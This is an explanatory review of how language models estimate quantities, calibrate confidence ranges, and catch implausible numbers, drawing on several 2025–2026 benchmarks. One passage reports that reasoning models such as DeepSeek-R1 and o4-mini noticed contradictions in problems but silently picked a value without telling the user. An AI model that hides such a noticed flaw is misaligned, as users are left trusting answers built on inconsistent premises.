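Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error of each answer, measured in orders of magnitude, into three parts:

error = *μ* + *c* + *u*.

Here *μ* is the model's average error over all questions, *c* is the additional error shared by all its answers to one question, and *u* is the remaining random error in a single answer. Suppose the true value is a million and a model's answers scatter between 8,000 and 12,000. Averaging them removes the scatter and gives about 10,000, which is still 100 times too low.

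If *A* is the variance of *c* across questions and *B* is the average variance of *u*, the shared part of the variance is

*ρ* = *A* / (*A* + *B*).

For the median model, *ρ* was 0.906. In terms of squared error, a team of *N* answers from the same model is then worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For a team of thirty this comes to 1.1.

Averaging thirty answers to each question reduced the typical error by 1.7% for the median model and by 5.4% at most. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the answers to each question had scattered around the right value instead of a wrong one. The result was similar on 500 Science Olympiad questions, where *ρ* was 0.887. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used the same 500 questions to test the ranges that models state around their estimates.

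Different models tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. For example, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the change typically occurring at about two million. For Qwen2.5-72B, the fitted trend predicts an estimate about 200 times too low when the true value is a trillion and about 20 times too high when it is 100.

This pull explains only 17% of the shared error for the median model, and it may be a sensible response to ignorance. Half the reference answers lie between about 60 and 40,000,000, so a model that has no idea does best to guess somewhere in that range. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction on questions with known answers, it didn't spread the estimates further apart. After they removed the pull from the data, different models' errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. They can't tell how much of this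 correlation comes from similar training text and how much from the questions themselves.

Taking the median of a model's answers mainly protects against wild ones, so it helps much more when the answers scatter widely. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked older models 15 questions, such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. A single answer from Llama 2 70B missed by an average of 29 times the true value, while the median of 30 answers missed by 0.49 times, slightly better than the 0.57 for a group of people. For GPT-4, which rarely gave wild answers, taking the median reduced the error only from 1.04 to 1.00.

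Stronger models may also gain more than 1.7% on some questions. In Brenne and Meske's sample, averaging 30 answers cut Gemini's error on blood donations from 17% to 1%, but cut Claude's error on petrol only from 88% to 86%.

### Debate, mixed teams and different prompts

Letting models discuss their estimates made them agree without making them much more accurate. In teams of five copies of the same model, each copy saw the others' answers and revised its own twice. The typical disagreement within a team fell by 93%, while the shared error barely changed. Total error was 2.1% lower than that of a single answer, but the process used fifteen times as much computation. Discussion made 4 of the 15 models significantly worse.

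Even that small gain probably didn't come from the discussion. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's did at least as well. (A software fault showed some copies a garbled version of a teammate's answer, but leaving out the affected teams didn't change these results.)

Mixing models helped more. A team of five different models with similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than those models had in single-model teams. But none of 4,928 possible mixtures was significantly better than a team of only GPT-OSS-20B. Mixing can help when models err in opposite directions. On Brenne and Meske's subway question, GPT-5 and Gemini overestimated the cost while Claude underestimated it, and pooling their answers reduced the average error from 110% to 72%.

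Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried giving the members of a mixed team different instructions. One member was told to state a value that the answer must be above and one that it must be below, tighten the weaker limit, and report the square root of the two limits' product. Limits of 1,000 and 1,000,000 would give about 32,000. Other members compared the quantity with a similar known one, worked backwards from the units, or used one of two other methods. Together, the five methods reduced the team's error by 4.6%, but after a correction for the six variations tested, this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.089).

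There is no separate result for bracketing. A second test also included it as one of several hints but gave each model only one of them, so the effect of the hint can't be separated from that of the model. All these prompts were also a poor test of bracketing because they asked for the final number before the reasoning. A model that followed the instruction gave its estimate before writing down either limit.

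When the models listed their factors and a calculator multiplied them, the error grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that the main problem was the choice of factors, and that multiplying several wrong factors can produce a larger error than a single wrong guess.

These findings come from small and mid-sized open models. The researchers tested no frontier models, switched off extended reasoning and limited each response to 1,024 tokens. The model in Sentinel's concrete example wrote out its reasoning first and still failed because it started from the wrong tonnage, but that is a single case.

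Evidence on newer models is thin and mostly concerns probabilities rather than physical quantities. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Among other things, Jhang varied whether a model gave a single estimate or five weighted ones in the same response. Of 45 preplanned tests, only one found an effect larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and that effect was an increase in error for GPT-OSS-120B.

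### From estimating to checking

A model that estimates well could check a claim by estimating the quantity itself and flagging the claim if the two numbers differ by more than some factor *k*. For this to work, the estimate must be accurate enough and must not share the claim's error. The model must also make the estimate without being asked, compare the two numbers correctly, and act when they differ by too much.

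The small models aren't accurate enough. With *k* at 10, a single estimate from the best of Fortuna and Bertalanič's 15 models would wrongly flag 48% of correct answers to the REALFP questions, and a single estimate from the worst would wrongly flag 78%. Models from late 2025 look accurate enough on Brenne and Meske's five questions, but there is no broader test of named models.

A moderately wrong estimate can also catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other. The model in the concrete example estimated the filled share of the canyon at about 0.05% instead of 0.28%. With *k* at 10, it would flag a claim of 2.8%, which is ten times too high. But it would accept a claim of 0.028%, which is ten times too low but closer to the model's estimate than the true value is.

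When a model checks its own claim, the main weakness is that the check is not independent of the claim. If most of the model's error on a question recurs in every answer, a second estimate will usually agree with the first even when the first is wrong. Another model is only a somewhat better checker, because models tend to err on the same questions. Using a model to check people's claims is more promising, because a mistake such as a person's misplaced decimal point is unrelated to the model's own errors.

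Even then, seeing the claim may pull the model's estimate towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Jhang measures this by showing a model a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low and comparing the estimates that follow:

anchoring = (ln *e*_high − ln *e*_low) / (ln *a*_high − ln *a*_low),

where *a* is the number shown and *e* is the resulting estimate. A value of 0 means that the model ignores the number, and 1 means that its estimate moves just as far as the number does. According to Jhang's review of earlier work, some studies found less anchoring in larger and reasoning models, while one from 2026 found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the number. A model that is prone to anchoring will raise fewer alarms than its accuracy on a benchmark would suggest.

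Estimation benchmarks can't show whether a model makes estimates unprompted, because every question requires one. Comparing two numbers is a separate skill that small models sometimes lack, as their trouble with 5.7 × 10² and 580 showed. Asking a model to look for mistakes also doesn't guarantee that it will fix them. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the revision prompt told models to look for wrong units, lost powers of ten and arithmetic slips. This reduced the error by only 0.029 orders of magnitude, or about 1%, when models couldn't see teammates' answers.

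A model can do some checks, such as units and arithmetic, even if it cannot estimate the quantity.

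## How uncertain an estimate is, and which false claims it can expose

A check should tolerate more disagreement between a claim and its estimate when the estimate is likely to be further off. Researchers can measure the likely error by testing the model on questions with known answers. They can also prompt the model for a confidence level, which is quicker and works for new questions, but helps only if that confidence level is accurate.

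### Calibration and its scores

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. For a numerical estimate, a model can give a range, such as "95% sure the value is between 2,000 and 50,000". Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside such ranges. If 13 out of 20 ranges contain the true value, coverage is 65%, whereas about 19 out of 20 should contain it if they are 95% ranges.

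Coverage alone is easy to game. A model that answers "between zero and infinity" nine times out of ten, and gives an absurd range the tenth time, has a coverage of exactly 90%. The Winkler interval score prevents this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

score = (*U* − *L*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from the true value to the range).

Here *L* and *U* are the ends of the range, and *α* is the share of misses that the stated confidence allows, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. Lower scores are better. Measured in orders of magnitude, a 90% range from 1,000 to 100,000 is 2 wide, so it scores 2 if it contains the true value. If the true value is a million, the range misses by 1 and scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22. A more cautious range from 100 to 10 million is 5 wide and contains the true value in both cases, so it scores 5 either way. If these are the only two possibilities, the narrower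 range has the better expected score when the chance of a million is below 15%.

Some researchers ask for a full probability distribution instead of a range. They can score it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the value being at most *x*, and *y* is the true value, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*,

where 1[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model thinks that a school has either 400 or 500 pupils, with equal probability, and the true number is 400. Between 400 and 500, *F* is 0.5 when it should be 1, so the score is 0.5² × 100 = 25. A model that was certain of 500 would score 1² × 100 = 100, which is simply the size of its error.

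The Brier score is for answers that are either right or wrong. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Ten such answers average 0.09 if nine are right, but 0.33 if only six are. A model that makes enough confident errors therefore does worse than one that always says 50%, which would score 0.25.

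### FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident*, published in October 2025, introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of the ranges that models give for Fermi problems. Its 1,000 questions come from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and each reference answer is a power of ten, such as 10¹¹ for the number of pounds of ants on Earth. The researchers set aside half the questions for testing. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all cheap models at the time, for ranges at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%.

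On average, the 99% ranges contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly improved coverage. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges.

The answer key contains at least one error. It gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres, and a penny 19 millimetres across takes up a square of 361 square millimetres, so the answer should be about 3 × 10¹⁴, 30 times as many. A range that contained the right number but not the official one would have counted as a miss. But errors in the key could explain the whole shortfall only if about a third of the reference answers were wrong.

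### Repairing the ranges with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that widens a model's ranges by an amount learned from its past misses. The version used with FermiEval has four steps.

1. Have the model give a range for each of *n* questions with known answers.
2. For each question, calculate how far the true value *y* lies outside the range: *s* = max(*L* − *y*, *y* − *U*). This is negative if the true value is inside.
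3. Sort the *n* values of *s* from smallest to largest. Calculate (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), round it up to a whole number *k*, and take the *k*th value in the list. Call it *q*.
4. Extend every new range by *q* at both ends.

Suppose there are nine questions, the target is 80%, and the sorted values of *s*, in orders of magnitude, are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. The original ranges therefore contained five of the nine true values. The method takes the eighth value because 0.8 × 10 = 8, so *q* is 2. A new range from 10³ to 10⁵ becomes 10¹ to 10⁷.

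If the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones, the repaired ranges will contain the true value at least 80% of the time on average. The method needs no assumption about why the model was overconfident. But the guarantee covers the questions as a group, not each one. This version adds the same *q* to every range, so it would widen even the model's range for the number of days in a year by two orders of magnitude at each end.

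In FermiEval, the repair brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models. At the 99% level, it cut their average Winkler score from 293 to 119, a drop of 59% (54% in the abstract). At the 90% level, the score fell from 29 to 22, which is still poor, because a model would get the same score by giving ranges 22 orders of magnitude wide that always contained the true value.

The researchers also tried reading the probability that GPT-4o mini assigned to each power of ten, instead of asking it for a range. This method doesn't require questions with known answers, and it raised coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. But at the 90% level, its ranges had a worse Winkler score than the original ones, 33 against 28.

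### Why the ranges are too narrow

The researchers suggest that a model ignores the tails of its own distribution over possible answers. Under their "perception tunnel" hypothesis, each response draws on only one slice of that distribution. The slice contains a fixed share *β* of the probability, and its position varies between responses. The model then gives a 99% range for the slice as if it were the whole distribution.

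If the full distribution is itself well calibrated, this predicts

coverage = *β* × stated confidence,

so coverage can never exceed *β*. The table compares this prediction, with *β* set to 0.65, with a simpler explanation: that the model's belief is an ordinary bell curve that is too narrow by a constant factor. That factor is set to 2.8, which makes the prediction match at the 99% level.

| Stated confidence | GPT-4o mini's coverage | Predicted by the tunnel | Predicted by a narrow bell curve |
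|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 44% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 52% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The tunnel explanation fits these numbers much better. But the model would also produce them if it gave its usual range whatever percentage the prompt named, and that explanation doesn't assume a hidden distribution.

The researchers prove that, if the hypothesis is true and each response draws on a different slice, one can recover the full distribution by asking many times and combining the lowest lower ends and the highest upper ends. This doesn't help when the full distribution is centred on the wrong value, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found that small models mostly repeat the same error on these same questions.

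### OpenEstimate: what a model's estimate is worth

An estimate's quality can also be measured by how much data it could replace. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) does this with 178 statistics from a US health survey, a database of company funding and a collection of job advertisements. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury is within a certain range. The researchers chose such conditions at random so that a model was unlikely to have seen the answer in its training data.

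Models gave each estimate as a probability distribution. The researchers compared each model's estimate with one based on a few randomly chosen records, such as those of five people from the relevant group. This is a modest standard, because if adults' weights have a standard deviation of 20 kilograms, the average weight of five adults typically differs from the true average by 20/√5, or about 9 kilograms.

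Overall, the models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates made from five records, but this varied a lot by subject. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models in the study. The second and third columns show how often its estimate was closer to the truth than the estimate from the records.

| Data | Closer than 5 records | Closer than 30 records | CRPS divided by that of 5 records |
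|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 74% | 38% | 1.17 |
| Company funding | 51% | 51% | 1.01 |
| Job advertisements | 37% | 9% | 2.42 |

Company funding is probably the exception because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even 30 records give a poor idea of the average.

A CRPS ratio above 1 means the model's distribution was worse than the one from five records. For job advertisements it was much worse. Still, updating o4-mini's distribution with five records beat using the five records alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

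Changing the prompt or increasing reasoning effort made little difference. The researchers left Llama 3.1 8B out of most of the analysis because it misread the units and its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models'. This happened even though the prompt included a warning that entering 30 as the logarithm of a 30-dollar value would imply 10 trillion dollars, and an instruction to convert the number back and see whether it made sense.

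### Newer models

None of the 2026 studies repeats FermiEval's questions on a current model, but three of them measure coverage on other numerical tasks. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models for population statistics from memory, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked for forecasts of 1,000 quantities in the news and let models search older articles first. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models data to analyse and asked for the size of a causal effect.

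| Study | Model | Stated confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 95% | 20% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 43% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79% |
| Leban and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% |

Every model in all three studies was overconfident. The tasks differ too much to rank the models from the table, but on the same task, newer or larger models usually did better than older or smaller ones in the same family. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 10% coverage, while Opus 4.5 reached 43%.

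The forecasting results were much worse for large quantities. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000. Unlike GPT-4o mini, the newer models widened their ranges when the prompt asked for 95% instead of 80%, but not by enough. Coverage was also higher when the prompt named a percentage at all. Without one, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%.

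The evidence on whether more reasoning effort helps is mixed. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit. In the forecasting study, more effort raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but didn't improve GPT-5.1's. Searching the web doesn't reliably help either. In a small test by Hobor and colleagues, it more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error.

In the data-analysis study, 72% of the ranges that missed were centred about right but too narrow, and the typical one needed to be 2.7 times as wide. This kind of error is easy to repair. When a model estimates from memory, the centre is often wrong, so a repaired range has to be much wider. Hobor and colleagues used a form of conformal prediction that widens each range in proportion to its original width, and they report that ranges had to grow by a factor of 2 to 5. But their formula extends the new range by *q* times the full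 original width on each side of the estimate, so with *q* between 2 and 5, the new range is 4 to 10 times as wide as the original.

The width of a model's range gives some indication of how far off its estimate is. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all the models they studied gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off. Brenne and Meske measured the same tendency as a rank correlation, which was 0.57 for GPT-5 and 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

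Results for right-or-wrong questions are better for some models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, scored 0.251, no better than saying 50% every time. The Brier score reflects knowledge as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 75% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 4.6 answered 69%, but Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly better Brier score because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

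Other recent models are still badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as research agents that answer questions from evidence. When the evidence was easy to find, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90% or more, averaging 98.5%. If that confidence had been accurate, about two answers would have been wrong, but 21 were. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under the same conditions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates were far too high overall, although they tended to be higher for the conjectures it did settle.

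### Which errors a check can catch

Overconfident ranges make poor checks. If Claude Opus 4.5 rejected every claim outside its 95% range, it would reject 57% of the true answers to Hobor and colleagues' questions instead of the expected 5%. Setting the tolerance from the model's measured errors is safer.

Suppose that an estimate's errors, in orders of magnitude, follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*. About two-thirds of estimates are then within *σ* of the truth, and 95% are within 2*σ*. Let the check's tolerance be *t* orders of magnitude, so that *t* = 1 is the same as *k* = 10. If the claim is wrong by *m* orders of magnitude, it differs from the estimate by *m* on average, and the probability of a flag is

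*P* = Φ((*m* − *t*)/*σ*) + Φ((−*m* − *t*)/*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its centre. For a true claim *m* is 0, and *P* is the false alarm rate. With *σ* = 0.5 and *t* = 1 it is 2 × Φ(−2), or 4.6%.

| Claim | *σ* = 0.5, *t* = 1 | *σ* = 1.5, *t* = 1 | *σ* = 1.5, *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4.6% flagged | 50% | 4.6% |
| Wrong by a factor of 10 | 50% | 59% | 10% |
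| Wrong by a factor of 100 | 98% | 77% | 25% |
| Wrong by a factor of 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

A good estimator (*σ* = 0.5) catches nearly all hundredfold errors and half of tenfold errors. With *σ* = 1.5 and the same tolerance, the check flags half of all true claims, so a flag is only weak evidence of an error. Raising the tolerance to a factor of 1,000 brings the false alarm rate back to 4.6%, but the check then misses three-quarters of hundredfold errors.

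In general, setting *t* to 2*σ* keeps false alarms below 5%, and the check then catches 98% of errors of size 4*σ*. An error of that size is a factor of 100 when *σ* = 0.5 and a factor of a million when *σ* = 1.5.

An estimator with *σ* = 1.5 gets about 26% of its answers within a factor of three, which falls in the 12 to 34% range that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured for small models on REALFP. Current models do much better on some subjects. Half of Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of population statistics were within about 23% of the truth, which suggests that its *σ* is around 0.15 and that a check using these estimates would reliably catch errors of a factor of four.

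That is probably too optimistic, because real errors include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. For example, when the models were asked what percentage of Americans had various health conditions and habits, their median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. If just 3% of an otherwise good estimator's answers are wildly wrong, its false alarm rate rises from 4.6% to about 7.4%.

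### When most claims are true

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 claims (5%) are off by a factor of 100 and the rest are right. With *σ* = 0.5 and *t* = 1, the check flags 49 of the wrong claims and 43 of the right ones, so only 53% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of claims are wrong, that share falls to 18%.

The less accurate estimator does far worse. With *σ* = 1.5 and *t* = 1, it flags about 480 true claims and 38 false ones, so only 7% of its flags are correct.

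Loosening the tolerance *t* from 1 (a factor of 10) to 1.5 (a factor of about 30) reduces the good estimator's false alarms from 43 to about 3. The estimator still catches 42 of the 50 wrong claims, and 94% of its flags are correct, but it would catch only 16% of tenfold errors instead of half.

The best tolerance depends on what happens to flagged claims. If a person or a search tool looks the numbers up, flags are well worth checking even when only half are right. If the model instead replaces every flagged number with its own estimate, the stricter check would remove 49 wrong claims but also overwrite 43 correct ones.

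### Why re-estimating one's own answer is a weak check

So far the claim and the estimate have come from separate sources. When a model checks its own answer, their errors are correlated. Let both errors have standard deviation *σ*, and let their correlation be *ρ*. The variance of their difference is *σ*² + *σ*² − 2*ρσ*², so the typical disagreement is

*σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)).

For small open-weight models, Fortuna and Bertalanič put *ρ* at 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. The typical disagreement is 0.45*σ* when *ρ* = 0.9, 0.89*σ* when *ρ* = 0.6, and 1.41*σ* when the estimates are independent.

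Suppose the first answer is 100 times too high, an error of 2 orders of magnitude. The second will be too high by 2*ρ* orders of magnitude on average. For the same model, that is 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 63, so the two answers differ on average by only 0.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.6. The second answer varies around its average with a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 − *ρ*²).

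The table shows the effect on the good estimator (*σ* = 0.5). Each tolerance is set so that the check flags 4.6% of answers that are exactly right.

| Second estimate | *ρ* | Tolerance | Hundredfold errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.9 | factor of 2.7 | 14% |
| Another model | 0.6 | factor of 6.3 | 50% |
| Independent source | 0 | factor of 10 | 98% |

With *σ* = 1.5, the three figures are 6%, 10% and 25%. The same-model check is then almost useless, because it flags wrong answers barely more often than right ones. Nobody has published these correlations for current frontier models on Fermi problems, so the exact percentages may not apply to those models.

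Re-estimating works much better when the mistake is a slip, such as a zero dropped while writing out the answer, than when it is a false belief, because a fresh estimate will probably not repeat the slip. With *σ* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0.9, the model's two estimates typically differ by about 0.22 orders of magnitude without a slip. A tolerance of a factor of 2.8 keeps false alarms at 4.6% and catches 99% of tenfold slips, while an independent estimator of the same accuracy catches only half.

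## Spotting implausible claims in a question or a text

Models often work with numbers from a question or a document, and some of those numbers cannot be right. Researchers use two conditions to test whether models notice. In the asked condition, they tell the model to look for a fault, while in the unasked condition they hide the fault in an ordinary task, such as a problem to solve. Models do much worse in the unasked condition, which is closer to everyday use because people who paste a wrong number into a chat usually don't know that it is wrong.

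### Word problems that make no sense

An old trick question goes, "There are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship ..." In the original 1980 study, 78% of first- and second-graders combined the two numbers into an age, such as 36.

Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, gave this question and 286 other word problems to five OpenAI models, five times each. They added GPT-5 after its release in August 2025. The instructions said only that the model was solving a mathematical word problem and did not ask it to look for implausible claims. The problems fall into four types.

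| Type | Problems | Example | What a good answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 213 | Divide 36 cookies equally among 4 bags | The right calculation |
| Contextual | 27 | Saw 1-metre planks from 2.5-metre planks | Knowledge of the world: two leftover half-metres don't make a plank |
| Weird | 20 | Count the female unicorns in Scotland | The right calculation, despite the unreal setting |
| Nonsensical | 27 | Work out the captain's age | An objection, or a stated assumption that repairs the problem |

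One of the researchers classified all 7,175 answers by hand. o3 solved every standard problem correctly in all five runs, so it never rejected a sound one. With nonsensical problems, all five models declined to answer about a third of the time. But o3 solved the problem as given in 29% of its answers, and in another 16% it noticed something odd but continued. GPT-4.1 also continued when its calculation left a girl with −3 peaches, "which is unusual, but let's continue as per the math". o3 accepted a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, more than 22 years, and multiplied it by $275 a week.

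Strohmaier and colleagues also report results for 39 classic trick problems from research on schoolchildren, nearly all of them contextual or nonsensical. The share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 to 72% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for GPT-5, with o3 slightly below GPT-5. These problems have been in print since the 1980s and 1990s, so the newer models may have learned some of the answers. The models mostly declined to answer questions that plainly have nothing to do with the numbers given, such as the captain's age, but they missed subtler faults more often.

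### The same faults, asked and unasked

Comparing the two conditions shows whether a model that misses a fault could have found it. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*, using their Unreasonable Math Problems benchmark. They had GPT-4 rewrite 150 school problems so that each contained a fault, edited the results by hand, and kept the originals as a control. Some of the new problems lacked necessary information or contradicted themselves. Others described impossible events (a hamster giving birth to kittens), assumed something false (that there can be half a person), or misused units (a length in grams).

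Ma and colleagues showed models short statements with false assumptions or misused units and asked about them directly. GPT-3.5 recognised 93% of the false assumptions and 100% of the misused units, and Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, recognised at least 73% of each. But when GPT-3.5 had to solve the flawed problems step by step, it flagged only 33% of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had edited the problems to make the faults less conspicuous.

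They also tried two prompts that asked for a check. One told the model to judge whether the problem was reasonable. The other, their own design, told it to criticise the problem first, then calculate, then draw a conclusion. They report the results as the share of flawed problems flagged and as a combined score called F1. If *c* is the number of flawed problems caught, *m* the number missed and *a* the number of false alarms, then

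F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *m* + *a*).

With the criticise-first prompt, GPT-3.5 caught 132 of the 150 flawed problems. Its F1 was 0.75, so it must have also wrongly flagged 70 of the 150 sound problems, or 47%.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, flawed problems flagged | GPT-3.5, sound problems flagged | GPT-4, flawed problems flagged | GPT-4, sound problems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve step by step | 33% | 2% | 75% | 5% |
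| Judge whether the problem is reasonable | 41% | 3% | 84% | 5% |
| Criticise, calculate, conclude | 88% | 47% | 95% | 11% |

The criticise-first prompt therefore made GPT-3.5 flag plausible and implausible claims alike, while GPT-4 gained 20 points with only a few more false alarms. Both models are now outdated, but the table shows why a high detection rate in the asked condition means little without the false alarm rate.

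Li, Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (May 2025). They started from 1,200 mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level, and gave each one a flaw. Half received a contradiction, such as a statement that 10% of a library's books are in German followed by a statement that 20% are. The other half came with a partly or fully worked solution that contained a mistake, and the model had to finish the solution or answer a related question. Every flawed problem appeared once as an ordinary task and once with an instruction to check for errors. A response counted only if it identified and explained the flaw.

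| Model | Flaws reported, unasked | Flaws reported, asked |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 69% |

All 15 models in the study reported far more flaws when asked to. When not asked, they did best on direct contradictions and worst when they had to continue a flawed solution. They also reported fewer flaws in harder mathematics. DeepSeek-V3, for example, reported about 48% of them in the easiest problems and 29% in the hardest. None of the study's measures counts false alarms on the original problems, so the results when models were asked may look better than they are.

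Some of the models noticed flaws that they didn't report. In one problem, Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the problem also gives the amount she used as 182 yards. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the two figures contradict each other and went back over them several times. It then chose 182 and gave a total of 364 yards, without telling the user that the question was inconsistent. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in o3-mini and o4-mini, so o4-mini's 4% probably includes many flaws that it noticed but didn't report. Flawed problems also made the reasoning models write much more. On the easiest set, o3-mini's responses to flawed problems were 3.9 times as long as its responses to the sound originals.

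The way a question introduces a falsehood affects whether a model catches it, too. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small open model, on false versions of 25 facts, each presented in five framings. The model made 18 errors when the question took the falsehood for granted, and between one and four in each of the other framings. It correctly answered all 20 control questions with true premises. The facts weren't specifically numerical, but users' questions usually take wrong numbers for granted in the same way.

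### Altered figures in factual claims

In fact-checking, the model is always asked to check a claim and given evidence to compare it with. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested how well models make that comparison when the numbers in a claim are changed. The study took true claims from fact-checking websites, altered the figures so that they no longer matched the evidence, and asked models whether each claim was true or false. The table gives the share of altered claims that three of the models each correctly called false.

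| Alteration | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by 10% and written in words | 57% | 86% | 84% |
| Raised or lowered by 40–50%, then rounded | 68% | 94% | 95% |
| Replaced by a random number of the same length | 79% | 89% | 97% |
| Minus sign put before a percentage | 25% | 33% | 55% |
| Digits hidden behind # signs | 11% | 20% | 26% |

The last two rows make the models look worse than they probably are. A claim with hidden digits is incomplete rather than false. The models often treated the minus sign as a typo, as many human readers would, and that test used only 51 claims. The stronger models did well on ordinary alterations, but GPT-4o-mini missed 43% of the figures that were 10% too high and spelled out in words.

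Models often called true claims false. GPT-5 did so for 24% of the unaltered true claims, and GPT-4o-mini for 15%. When Aarnes and Setty replaced an exact figure with a correct range, for example "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 56% of the claims. With its reasoning switched on, Gemini caught 88% of the claims altered with a minus sign after seeing a few examples of altered claims, up from 59% without them, but it also rejected 37% of the unaltered claims, up from 28%.

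This test is easier than a sanity check in one respect, because the right number is in the evidence. A model can reject a claimed revenue of fifty million dollars without any other information about the company if the figure in the evidence is five million. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model would flag the fifty million as implausible if it had only the claim.

### Errors in scientific papers

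A model can also be asked to check a whole paper, but then it has to find the error among thousands of correct statements. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark built from 83 recent papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Like the multiplication error in the black plastic study, these errors were found only after the work was public. They include 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images, and 18 cases in which values in the text, tables and figures disagree.

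Of the ten models tested in May 2025, o3 did best. It found 21% of the listed errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported were on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with 10% and 3%.

The 6% may be too low, because SPOT counts every reported error that isn't on its list as a false alarm. Son and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the papers contain other genuine errors, but *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to find many errors in published AI papers. Researchers examined all 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 papers. They confirmed 263 (83%), more than four per paper, and judged 86 of those to be substantive. The field and the model were different, so the 83% can't simply replace SPOT's figure, but a paper with one known error could easily contain several more.

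The same checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. It caught 67% of the mistakes in formulas, 62% of those in tables and figures, and 56% of those in running text.

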